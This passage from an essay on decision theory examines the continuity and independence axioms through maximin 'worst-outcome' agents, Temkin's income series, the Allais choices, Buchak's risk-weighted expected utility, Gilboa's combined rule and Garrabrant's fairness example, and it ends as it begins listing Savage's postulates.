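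Someone can agree with Harsanyi about the flight and still refuse to risk death for a penny, because an excellent job is worth far more than a penny. A maximin agent can't treat the two cases differently, because it refuses such gambles whatever the size of the possible gain or loss.

### A disaster reached by small steps

In 2001 Larry Temkin argued that it is difficult to reject continuity only in extreme cases. He considers a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls by one dollar at a time to zero. Two judgements about this series seem plausible:

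- *Continuity for easy cases*: for any three neighbouring incomes, some gamble between the highest and the lowest is exactly as good as the middle one.
- *Discontinuity in the extreme case*: no gamble between the highest income in the series and zero is as good as the second-highest, because an extra dollar isn't worth any risk of losing everything.

Temkin claimed that these judgements are inconsistent with transitivity and substitution, the principle that lets us swap equally good prizes. He gave the impression that transitivity was at fault. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof assumes that a lottery's value is its expected utility, with real numbers as utilities. That assumption implies continuity in every case, so the proof is circular.

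Their own proof does not use the assumption. Suppose there are five outcomes, ranked a to e from best to worst, and, for simplicity, that the right gamble between neighbours is always an even chance.

1. Outcome d is as good as an even chance of c or e.
2. Outcome c is as good as an even chance of b or d. If we substitute the first gamble for d, c is as good as a lottery that gives b with probability 1/2, c with probability 1/4 and e with probability 1/4.
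3. Outcome b is as good as an even chance of a or c. If we substitute the second lottery for c, b is as good as a lottery that gives a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, c with probability 1/8 and e with probability 1/8.

So b is as good as a lottery that risks the worst outcome and offers nothing better than a. Other odds change the chance of e, but it is a product of positive probabilities and so is never zero. The same holds for a longer series.

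The final lottery can also give b or c, so this isn't quite continuity. Strict independence and completeness let us remove these prizes. If c is as good as a lottery that gives c a quarter of the time, then c must be as good as what that lottery gives the rest of the time, which is b with probability 2/3 and e with probability 1/3. We can put this into the third step and remove b in the same way, which shows that b is as good as a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of e.

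The risk the agent has to accept may be extremely small. If the agent is more cautious and wants odds of ten to one at every step, the acceptable chance of e falls from 1/4 to 1/1,111. Over the million steps of Temkin's series, it would be one divided by a number with about a million digits. A chance that small would satisfy continuity in the extreme case, even though the axiom sounds like a demand to gamble with one's livelihood for a dollar.

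Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider several ways to avoid even this conclusion. One is to deny that a series of small losses can lead to a disaster, on the grounds that disasters are infinitely worse or worse in a respect that always takes priority. But it is hard to identify the dollar at which income becomes infinitely less valuable. Giving one respect absolute priority also has an odd consequence for lotteries, since the slightest increase in the risk of death would outweigh any other benefit.

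Another way out is to reject substitution, which is controversial, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a similar argument works without it, provided that continuity for easy cases also covers lotteries. Outcome d is as good as some gamble between c and e, so that gamble, like d, is only slightly worse than c. Continuity for easy cases then applies to b, c and the gamble. We can repeat this step up to the top of the series.

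They conclude that we should reject continuity for easy cases. Somewhere in the series, a satisfactory income is followed by an unsatisfactory one. Someone guaranteed a satisfactory life might reasonably refuse to take any risk of an unsatisfactory one for a small gain, even though the two lives differ by only a dollar. If the boundary is vague, there is no step at which continuity clearly fails. They compare this with the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

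I find the refusal harder to defend at this boundary than in the case of death, because the loss is one dollar. A boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory lives wouldn't help a worst-outcome agent anyway, because that agent rejects continuity at every step, including steps between two excellent incomes. It does satisfy transitivity and substitution.

K. K. Jensen, who is not the Jensen whose axioms appear above, doubts that there is a real puzzle and regards the inconsistency as merely a corollary of expected utility theory. *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom* (2012) proves a stronger result than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do, but it uses only the order of the outcomes, whereas Temkin appeals to the size of gains and losses. Jensen argues that Temkin combines two incompatible ideas of how values add up, and that once we separate them, one of the principles looks implausible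 under each idea. Roughly, a small enough risk of disaster can be worth taking for a small gain if the disaster is just the sum of many small losses, but if no gain can offset the disaster, we shouldn't expect every step towards it to be an easy case.

### Continuity for everything except catastrophes

Many people would like to take Harsanyi's flight and still refuse any risk of death for a penny. An agent who obeys independence can't do both if its preferences are complete and transitive and continuity holds among outcomes in which it survives. Suppose it is indifferent between the two jobs when the chance of a crash is one in a thousand, and values an extra penny as much as a one-in-a-billion chance of exchanging the poor job for the excellent one. It must then be willing to accept a risk of death of nearly one in a trillion for the penny.

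Stefánsson rejects independence, so this argument doesn't bind him. But he shows that dropping independence isn't enough to avoid continuity. He considers agents who, when there is no risk, want as much as possible of something continuous, such as lifetime income. Such an agent should accept a *downward trade-off*, in which some higher chance of the better prize in a gamble makes up for replacing the worse prize with the next outcome down. If a gamble between neighbouring outcomes is as good as the outcome between them, we can repeat this trade-off to lower the worse prize all the way to the catastrophe. A similar *upward trade-off* lets us raise the better prize and reduce its probability. Together with transitivity of indifference, the two trade-offs extend continuity from neighbouring outcomes to all of them.

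His solution is to assume continuity between neighbours and the downward trade-off only when the lower outcome isn't catastrophic, so the chain stops before it reaches a catastrophe. For gambles that do risk a catastrophe, he suggests *distance continuity*, under which such a gamble can be as good as a safe outcome if and only if its better prize is far enough above that outcome.

In his example there are ten outcomes, numbered from worst to best. Only outcome 1 is catastrophic, and "far enough" means at least seven places. Some gamble between outcomes 10 and 1 is as good as outcome 3, but no gamble between 9 and 1 is. No gamble that risks the catastrophe is as good as getting outcome 4 or better for certain.

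This agent can take a fatal risk for a large gain and refuse every fatal risk for a small one, which is close to what many people want. But it must violate substitution. Outcome 9 is as good as some gamble between 10 and 3, and outcome 3 is as good as some gamble between 10 and 1. Substitution would then make outcome 9 as good as some gamble between 10 and 1, which distance continuity rules out. Stefánsson acknowledges that some people may reject distance continuity because they think no improvement, however large, justifies any risk of a catastrophe. He finds that view too extreme, but a worst-outcome agent holds it about all losses, not just catastrophic ones.

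### Paying to remove a tiny risk

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson looks for a money pump that would show that violating continuity is irrational. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Suppose this person is about to receive two candy bars, with a tiny chance of dying instead. A trader offers to remove the risk for a small fee. The person prefers two bars minus the fee to one bar, and prefers one bar for certain to two bars with the risk. So the person pays, and would pay the same fee however small the risk was.

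An expected-utility maximiser would also pay to remove a risk, but the amount would shrink towards zero as the risk did. The worst-outcome agent would pay the same amount however small the risk was. It would give up $1.99 to turn a gamble that pays either $2 or nothing into a certain $2, even if the chance of getting nothing were one in a trillion.

This person gets a small risk removed in return for the money, whereas the victim of an ordinary money pump gets nothing. Gustafsson therefore needs a new premise, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which forbids paying an exploiter a fixed amount when the agent is arbitrarily likely to end up with just what they would have had anyway, minus the payment. He allows that this premise may be less plausible than the principle behind the other pumps, and calls his argument only "almost a money-pump argument".

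The new premise is also very close to what is in dispute. Someone who thinks that no candy bar is worth any risk of death will see nothing wrong with giving up part of a candy bar to avoid such a risk. The argument is more persuasive against a worst-outcome agent, who behaves this way even when the worst outcome is missing out on $2. That agent can't avoid the argument by rejecting independence. Gustafsson uses independence to rule out other violations of continuity, but his case against the worst-outcome agent needs only transitivity and the assumption that a strict preference remains when the preferred option is made worse by some small amount.

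The optimistic counterpart is an agent who prefers any chance of some wonderful prize, however small, to a good outcome for certain. It would pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of the prize. If the prize is infinitely valuable to it, it should pay any finite amount for that chance, which Gustafsson calls fanatic.

### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Continuity rules out this optimist, because it requires that a small enough chance of any given prize be worth less than the sure thing. But if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be, an agent can obey continuity and still let very unlikely outcomes determine its choices. Suppose a sure outcome has utility 1,000, and the alternative is a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, with utility 0 otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser prefers the gamble whenever the prize has a utility above 10¹⁵. If utility is unbounded,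 some possible prize is good enough, however small we make the probability. Very unlikely but very bad outcomes can determine the agent's choices in the same way.

Lotteries with infinitely many prizes can violate even the half of continuity that the worst-outcome agent obeys, which requires some mixture to be worse than the middle option. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2ⁿ if this happens on toss n. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite. If the payments are in units of utility, any chance of playing, however small, has a higher expected utility than any finite amount for certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pascal's wager has the same effect because it gives eternal life infinite value.

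One response is to put an upper limit on utility, which also gives cautious people some of what they wanted. Suppose death has utility 0, a good life has utility 0.999 and no outcome reaches 1. Then no improvement on the good life justifies a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. An agent with these utilities still obeys continuity, so it will accept a much smaller risk for a modest gain.

Another response, which goes back to the Bernoullis and still has defenders, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. An agent that does this prefers a billion dollars to one dollar, but if its cut-off is one in a million, it is indifferent between a one-in-ten-million chance of the billion and the same chance of the dollar. It therefore violates strict independence, as the worst-outcome agent does. Their mistakes are opposite, however, because this agent ignores a tiny chance of disaster that would determine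 the worst-outcome agent's choice.

### Why no set of choices can refute continuity

An agent violates continuity as a worst-outcome agent does only if it refuses a gamble at *every* positive probability of the bad outcome. Someone who refuses Harsanyi's flight when the chance of a crash is one in a thousand or one in a billion might still accept it at one in a trillion. If they refuse that too, there are smaller probabilities we haven't tried. However many refusals we observe, an expected-utility maximiser with a strong enough aversion to the bad outcome would have made the same ones.

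Some decision theorists consider continuity only a technical convenience. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote Peter Wakker's view that such assumptions are "merely 'technical'" and help the mathematics run smoothly. Itzhak Gilboa takes a similar view of separability, the condition Debreu used to construct a numerical score for uncountably many options. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) cites his view that we have to accept separability in order to use a certain mathematical model.

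But continuity can have consequences for behaviour when we combine it with other axioms. Strong enough forms of it force a transitive agent with any strict preference to have complete preferences. Khan and Uyanık emphasise an early theorem of this kind, which David Schmeidler proved in 1971. If such an agent has even one preferential gap, their preferences violate this kind of continuity. Samuel Eilenberg had already shown in 1941 that continuity and completeness imply transitivity for an agent who is never indifferent between two different options. Someone who adopts continuity for convenience may therefore be committing themselves to completeness or transitivity without intending to.

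*Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) quotes Köbberling and Wakker, who recommend stating the empirical content directly. They take this content to be mainly solvability, the existence of an option that exactly balances two others. They think assuming solvability is more natural than assuming a stronger continuity condition whose further implications for finite data are unclear.

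Continuity could be a norm even though we can't observe a violation of it. Norms of preference apply to what an agent is disposed to choose in every case, and sometimes we know the disposition without inferring it from choices. For example, we know that a worst-outcome agent violates continuity because we know its rule.

Treating continuity as a norm of rationality gives only limited grounds for criticising the pessimist. Harsanyi's New Yorker seems foolish for turning down an excellent job over a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash. Yet continuity permits that refusal, and refusal at any other probability, as long as the New Yorker would fly at some smaller nonzero one. Most of what looks unreasonable about the pessimist in practice is excessive caution, and an expected-utility maximiser can be just as cautious. But indifference between even one pair of gambles that differ only in their better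 prize distinguishes the pessimist from every expected-utility maximiser, and that indifference violates independence.

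## Is independence a requirement of rationality? The Allais choices

The worst-outcome agent violates independence when it prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1 but is indifferent once we mix each with an even chance of 0. This makes the agent irrational only if there is a good reason to obey independence, and the usual reason is that only one branch of a mixture happens.

### Only one branch will happen

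Things we own or consume together can affect each other's value. A left shoe is worth far more to someone who has the right shoe, so we can't value a pair by valuing each shoe separately. Economists call such goods complements. The alternative prizes in a lottery don't complement each other, because the winner gets only one of them. If a coin toss decides between a left shoe and a right shoe, the shoe the winner doesn't get can't make the other more useful.

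Fishburn and Wakker (1995) report in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already noted that the branches of a mixture are mutually exclusive and so can't be complements. The economist Paul Samuelson doubted independence until 1950, when Savage began to win him over. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, Samuelson (1952) credited his change of mind to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

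HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the argument with two travel agencies. One gives its customers a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both agencies then announce a 20% chance that customers will get a book of London theatre vouchers instead of a ticket. Vouchers go well with a trip to London, but nobody gets both, so they give you no reason to switch. Your choice of agency matters only if you get a ticket, and you still prefer the one to Paris.

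This reasoning counts heavily against the worst-outcome agent. Suppose two gambles depend on the same coin toss. Both pay 0 on tails, but on heads one pays 2 and the other pays 1. The agent is indifferent between them because their worst outcomes are the same. That indifference is hard to defend, since choosing the gamble with the higher prize loses nothing on tails and gains on heads.

But suppose the agencies replace the vouchers with a film set in Paris. Someone who chose the Paris agency may spend the film cursing their luck, while a customer of the London agency might enjoy it. Here the value of what you get depends on what you could have got, so one prize can spoil another even though you can't have both.

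The argument also has a more general gap. We choose a whole lottery before we know which branch will happen, and the lottery has features that none of its branches has, such as a guaranteed minimum. We can't infer whether we may care about those features from the fact that the branches exclude each other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing lotteries to combining masses, where replacing one object with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker reply that experience has established this for masses, but that many people's choices violate the corresponding principle for lotteries.

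### The choices

Savage presented his axioms at a colloquium in Paris in May 1952. At the same colloquium the French economist Maurice Allais presented choices in which, he thought, a reasonable person would violate independence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, there are two separate decisions:

- *Sure* gives $1 million for certain. *Almost* gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
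- *Eleven* gives an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. *Ten* gives a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer Sure to Almost and Ten to Eleven. Sure removes the possibility of ending up with nothing. With Ten or Eleven, you will probably end up with nothing, and a prize five times as large seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

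No utility function fits both preferences. If an expected-utility maximiser prefers Sure to Almost, then

u($1M) > 0.89·u($1M) + 0.1·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0).

Subtracting 0.89·u($1M) from both sides gives

0.11·u($1M) > 0.1·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0).

If the same agent prefers Ten to Eleven, then

0.1·u($5M) + 0.9·u($0) > 0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0).

Subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides gives

0.1·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1M),

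which contradicts the earlier result. We assumed nothing about u, so we can't explain the choices by saying that the fifth million matters less than the first, or that the person is very cautious.

Let B be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Sure is a mixture of $1 million with weight 0.11 and $1 million with weight 0.89. Almost replaces the first $1 million with B. Eleven and Ten are the same as Sure and Almost, respectively, except that the component with weight 0.89 is $0 instead of $1 million. Independence therefore requires the agent's preference in both choices to match its preference between $1 million and B.

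Allais had a related example in which the ratio of the winning probabilities is the same in both choices. Schmidt and Zank (2022) give a well-known later version in *Chance theory*. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would rank both pairs the same way.

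Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, shows that Allais meant these examples as an argument about "the rational man", as opposed to the real one, though textbooks often treat them as experiments that expected utility theory failed. A defender of independence therefore has to explain what is wrong with the choices, and can't simply reply that people are often irrational.

### Savage changes his mind

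HET Website repeats a story that Savage himself made the choices that independence forbids when Allais posed the problem to him. In his 1954 book, Savage admitted that both choices appealed to him and described how he talked himself out of them. In his argument, a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every option.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | $1M | $1M | $1M |
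| Almost | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Eleven | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Ten | $0 | $5M | $0 |

In each decision, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take. On the other eleven tickets, Sure is identical to Eleven and Almost is identical to Ten. Savage concluded that both decisions depended only on whether he would rather have the smaller prize for certain or ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He preferred the certain prize, so he kept his preference for Sure and switched from Ten to Eleven.

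This rests on the sure-thing principle, which requires the ranking of two acts not to depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Fishburn and Wakker prove that, given the usual ordering and continuity conditions, the principle is equivalent to independence for an agent who cares only about the probabilities of outcomes.

The table is persuasive, but it compares the options one ticket at a time, and Allais's point was about the options as wholes. Sure is a guarantee only because tickets 12 to 100 pay as well. If they pay nothing, no option guarantees anything. Someone who cares about having a guarantee can understand the table and still say that those tickets matter. Savage showed that a thoughtful person can come to regard the choices as a mistake, but that doesn't show that they are one.

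### Putting regret into the outcome

John Broome and others suggest that the choices may be reasonable without violating the axiom. A person who takes Almost and wins nothing has given up a certain million and might regret it. Their outcome is then "$0 and regret", which is worse than the $0 that most people who take Ten expect to get. Counting this as a separate outcome removes the contradiction.

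We can work out how bad the regret has to be. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $1 million at 1. Preferring Ten to Eleven requires the utility of $5 million to be above 1.1. If it is 1.5, then preferring Sure to Almost requires

1 > 0.89 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.01·u($0 and regret),

so the utility of "$0 and regret" must be below −4. The regret has to be more than four times as bad as winning a million dollars is good. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, a utility just below −1 is enough.

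The explanation also works only if the regret is greater when the million was certain. Suppose one draw settles all the options, as in Savage's table. Someone who takes Ten and draws ticket 1 knows that Eleven would have paid a million. If that causes the same regret as drawing ticket 1 after taking Almost, both options contain "$0 and regret" with probability 0.01, and the contradiction comes back.

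Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson built a theory around this dependence on what might have been. They start from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an agent gives a desirability to any proposition, and extend it to propositions about what would have happened. An agent can then prefer "I won nothing, and would have won nothing anyway" to "I won nothing, but could have had a guaranteed million". Such an agent can make the Allais choices while maximising desirability. Bradley and Stefánsson also concluded that the extra conditions needed to turn their desirability function back into an ordinary expected-utility function imply very implausible principles about belief.

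### If any feeling can enter the outcome

If we can always add a feeling to the outcome, it is hard to see how anyone could violate independence. Suppose an agent gives each lottery L a score V(L), by whatever method, and chooses the lottery with the highest score. We can describe each outcome as "x, obtained from lottery L" and give it the utility V(L), whatever x is. The expected utility of L is then V(L), because every outcome of L has that utility. Under this description, every such agent maximises expected utility, including one who scores lotteries by their worst outcomes.

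Broome's solution is nearly the same as Gustafsson's restriction on redescribing cyclic preferences. It counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that an agent might prefer one outcome to another even though rationality requires indifference. If we treat the two outcomes as one, our description leaves out that preference.

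Broome's restriction gives independence some content, but we then have to decide which feelings are reasonable before we can tell who violates the axiom. The Allais choices are consistent with independence if it is reasonable to mind losing a certain million more than losing a probable one, and violate it otherwise. We can no longer settle whether they violate it by pointing out that the branches are exclusive or by using Savage's table.

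The worst-outcome agent shows how much the restriction can exclude. It is indifferent between 0 for certain and any gamble between 2 and 0. To reproduce this indifference with disappointment, suppose 2 has a utility of 2, and 0 without disappointment has a utility of 0. Missing the prize must then have a utility of −2 in a gamble with an even chance of 2, and −198 in a gamble with a 99% chance. Disappointment may well be greater when success was likely, but nobody has a reason for it to grow at exactly the rate that cancels the better odds.

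We can also imagine cases with no disappointment. Suppose you choose among the Allais options for a stranger, who will receive any money won without learning where it came from, and you will never learn the result. Neither of you can regret the choice. If you still prefer Sure and Ten, regret isn't your reason, and adding it to the outcomes would misdescribe your preferences.

Redescription creates another problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs preferences over every lottery we can build from the outcomes. Once "$0 and regret at losing a certain million" is an outcome, one of these lotteries gives that outcome for certain. But someone who was certain to get nothing had no million to lose. The agent must therefore have preferences about impossible objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

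### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Allais thought the independence axiom was false. On his view, people may care about how spread out the possible utilities are as well as their average. His rule starts with a lottery's expected utility and adds a term that depends on the standard deviation and skewness of the utilities. Skewness measures whether the extreme results are mostly good or mostly bad.

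The philosopher Lara Buchak gave the most developed modern defence of the choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks that a rational agent has to decide how much weight to give to what happens in its worse states compared with its better ones, and that utilities and probabilities don't settle this. Her formula for an option's *risk-weighted expected utility* has the same form as Quiggin's, which we met when we dropped independence:

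REU = u(x₁) + Σ (u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)) · r(chance of xⱼ or better),

The outcomes again run from worst to best, and each term in the sum (from j = 2) is a possible improvement. The risk function r must have r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and must never fall as the probability rises. Buchak applies the formula to acts as well as lotteries. She proves that preferences obeying her axioms determine the agent's probabilities and risk function, and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

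Take someone who values every million dollars equally, so that the prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 5, and whose risk function is r(p) = p³. For Almost, the guaranteed minimum is 0. There is a 99% chance of rising to at least 1 and a 10% chance of rising a further 4, so

REU(Almost) = 0 + 1 × 0.99³ + 4 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.974.

Sure scores 1, so this person prefers Sure. Ten scores 5 × 0.1³ = 0.005 and Eleven scores 0.11³ ≈ 0.0013, so they also prefer Ten. They make the Allais choices without any regret or disappointment. Other risk functions describe agents with different attitudes to risk.

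| Risk function | Sure | Almost | Eleven | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 1 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| r(p) = p³ | 1 | 0.974 | 0.0013 | 0.005 |
| r(p) = 0 for every p below 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. The score for Almost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.39, which equals 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 5. The two formulas agree in general because an outcome's probability is part of the weight on every improvement up to that outcome, and u(x₁) plus those improvements equals the outcome's utility.

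If r is 0 for every probability below 1, the formula gives maximin. The worst outcome has a positive probability, so the chance of getting anything better is below 1. Every improvement therefore has weight 0, and only u(x₁) is left. This makes the worst-outcome agent a limiting case of Buchak's theory, but it makes only one of the two Allais choices. It prefers Sure to Almost, but is indifferent between Eleven and Ten because both could pay nothing.

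If Buchak's risk function r always rises with the probability, as p³ does, the agent strictly prefers a 99% chance of a prize to a 1% chance of it, whereas a maximin agent does not. Someone can therefore accept Buchak's defence of the Allais choices and still think maximin goes too far.

### Two reasons for caution

Buchak argues that expected utility theory treats two different reasons for avoiding risk as one. One person prefers one cup of coffee to an even chance of none or two because they can't tolerate a second cup. Another would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but wants a large possible gain before giving up a guaranteed cup. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only by assigning less additional utility to the second cup than to the first. In Buchak's theory, the utility function represents the first person's caution and the risk function represents the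 second's.

Matthew Rabin's 2000 theorem supports Buchak. If an expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. A utility function curved enough to explain the first refusal makes very large gains almost worthless. An agent with r(p) = p³ and utility equal to dollars also refuses the small bet, but accepts the larger one once the possible gain is above $7,000. The worst-outcome agent refuses both bets however large the possible gain, so it is more like Rabin's implausible expected-utility maximiser than like Buchak's agent.

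One objection is that nothing is really certain. Someone who takes Sure might still die the next day or lose the money in a lawsuit. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that if we describe the outcomes fully, as Buchak's theory requires, each option becomes a lottery over many possible lives, and it is no longer clear that her theory recommends the Allais choices. The problem is worse for a worst-outcome agent, because all four options then probably share the same worst life, which would leave the agent indifferent between them. The most discussed objections concern choices made over time. Other critics argue that agents like Buchak's will sometimes refuse free information or abandon their own plans.

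### Adding a minimum to an expectation

In *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria* (1988), Itzhak Gilboa proposed the rule we met earlier, which combines a lottery's expected utility with its minimum, as a new explanation of the Allais choices. Suppose an agent gives the expected utility a weight of 0.7 and the minimum a weight of 0.3, and the utilities are again 0, 1 and 5.

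- Sure scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.
- Almost scores 0.7 × 1.39 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.973.
- Eleven scores 0.7 × 0.11 = 0.077.
- Ten scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The agent prefers Sure and Ten. Moving from Sure to Almost raises the expectation but lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, while moving from Eleven to Ten leaves the minimum at 0. With these utilities, any weight on the minimum above about 0.28 and below 1 produces the same preferences. At a weight of 1, the agent is the worst-outcome agent and is indifferent between Ten and Eleven.

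Under Gilboa's rule, an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility whenever they have the same worst outcome. Violations should therefore disappear if we give every option a small chance of $0. Schmidt and Zank report that violations became much rarer when experimenters moved safe options slightly away from certainty.

The Allais choices also suggest why the worst outcome might matter to a sensible person. If you earn a fixed salary and may get a bonus, but have to book a hotel before you know about the bonus, you book the four-star hotel you are sure you can afford, even if the bonus would have paid for five stars. Money you can count on is more useful than money you may get later. This is a good reason to value a guaranteed minimum, but an expected-utility maximiser can have the same reason if we include the hotel in the outcome. The reason also doesn't apply when the lottery pays out immediately.

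Other evidence counts against the rule. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. The worst outcome of all four gambles is nothing, so Gilboa's agent should rank them by expected utility, but no utility function fits both preferences. Schmidt and Zank acknowledge that their theory, which also treats the worst outcome separately, can't explain this either. Schmidt and Zimper, in *Security and potential level preferences with thresholds*, point to further systematic violations when the bad outcome is very unlikely. They propose that people notice the worst outcome only when its probability is above some threshold. Gilboa's rule has no such threshold, so a one-in-a-billion chance of nothing lowers the minimum as much as a 50% chance does.

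Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, describe a pattern that neither Gilboa's rule nor Buchak's can produce. One gamble gives a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $200, and another gives a 10% chance of $150. Both otherwise pay $0. Someone might prefer the more spread-out gamble here, but prefer the other one when both pay $90 instead of $0. In Buchak's formula, the difference between the two gambles' scores is

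r(0.1) · (u($100) − u($150)) + r(0.05) · (u($200) − u($100)),

which doesn't contain the utility of the worst outcome, so raising that outcome can't reverse the preference. It can't do so under Gilboa's rule either, since the minimum stays the same for both gambles. In an experiment, Honda and Sun found reversals when they shifted the worst outcome in this way.

Buchak's and Allais's theories are about what is rational, so failing to predict behaviour doesn't refute them. But their case relies partly on so many people finding the Allais choices reasonable. If that counts in favour of permitting those choices, it is hard to explain why the popularity of other violations shouldn't count too.

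### Fairness and coin tosses

Another objection to independence is based on fairness rather than guarantees. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022), Scott Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob's preference for Boston is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because Bob will already have had a large chance of getting what he wants.

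As a couple, they prefer Boston to Atlanta. But they violate independence by preferring an 80% chance of California with Atlanta otherwise to the same chance of California with Boston otherwise.

Garrabrant's rule takes the geometric average of people's expected utilities. With two people who count equally, it ranks options by the product of the two people's expected utilities. We can choose numbers to see how the preference reverses.

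| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.197 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.172 |

California has a utility of 0.2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. The chance of California raises Bob's expected utility so much that another small gain adds proportionally less to his than the same gain adds to Alice's.

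The rule can also recommend tossing a coin. Suppose two people want the same indivisible gift, and each gets a utility of 1 from having it and 0 from going without. Giving it to either person makes the product of their utilities 0. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of one half, so the product is one quarter. An expected-utility maximiser never prefers a mixture to both of the options it combines, because the mixture's expected utility is an average of theirs and can't be higher than both.

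The usual reply is that fairness belongs in the outcome. "Alice gets the gift after a fair toss" differs from "Alice gets the gift because we picked her", and it is reasonable to prefer the fair version. Redescription is most convincing here, because unfair treatment really happens to a person and isn't invented to save an axiom. Similarly, "Boston, after Bob had a good chance of California" may be a less fair outcome than "Boston, when nobody had a chance of anything else". Bradley and Stefánsson's theory can also accommodate such preferences, because its outcomes can include what would have happened otherwise.

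The reply works less well for Alice and Bob than for the coin. How fair Boston is depends on exactly how likely California was, so we have to treat Boston as a different outcome for each probability. The theorem then requires preferences about impossible lotteries, such as one that gives "Boston, after an 80% chance of California" for certain. We can keep independence this way, but the couple can no longer use it to work out how their plans for the two places should be related.

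Someone might reply that a couple isn't an agent, so the axioms don't apply to it. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. A group that maximises a weighted sum can't prefer the coin toss, unless fairness is part of the outcome. Garrabrant thinks the same pattern makes sense for a single person with several competing desires. Someone who wants both to travel and to write might choose writing after having had a good chance of a long trip, even if the trip fell through. But one person can often compensate a neglected desire later, and would then have less reason to base the current choice on a trip that never happened.

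The worst-outcome agent can't appeal to fairness in this way. It never prefers a mixture to both of the options being mixed, because the mixture's worst outcome is the worse of those options' worst outcomes. A maximin rule favours the coin toss only if it averages over the results of the toss before taking the minimum. For example, if we score each way of allocating the gift by the lower of the two people's expected utilities, the toss scores 1/2 and giving the gift directly to either person scores 0.

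## Maximin without probabilities: Savage's postulates and Milnor's axioms

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries, so we can't apply them to a worst-state agent, which uses no probabilities. Savage and Milnor gave conditions for acts instead. An agent that satisfies Savage's postulates maximises expected utility using its own probabilities. Milnor's axioms are meant for an agent with no idea which states are more likely. The worst-state agent violates three of Savage's seven postulates, but it is the only agent that satisfies a particular six of Milnor's axioms.

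### Savage's seven postulates

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) used the postulates mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. An *event* is a set of states. An event is *null* if changing what acts yield in its states never affects the agent's preferences.

1. *Ordering* (P1). Preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
2. *Sure-thing principle* (P2). If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, replacing those shared outcomes with other shared outcomes doesn't change how the acts rank.
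3. *State-by-state monotonicity* (P3). Suppose two acts differ only on an event that isn't null, where one yields x and the other yields y. The agent prefers the act with x exactly when it prefers x to y.
4. *Prize independence* (P4). Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
5. *Non-triviality* (P5). The agent prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
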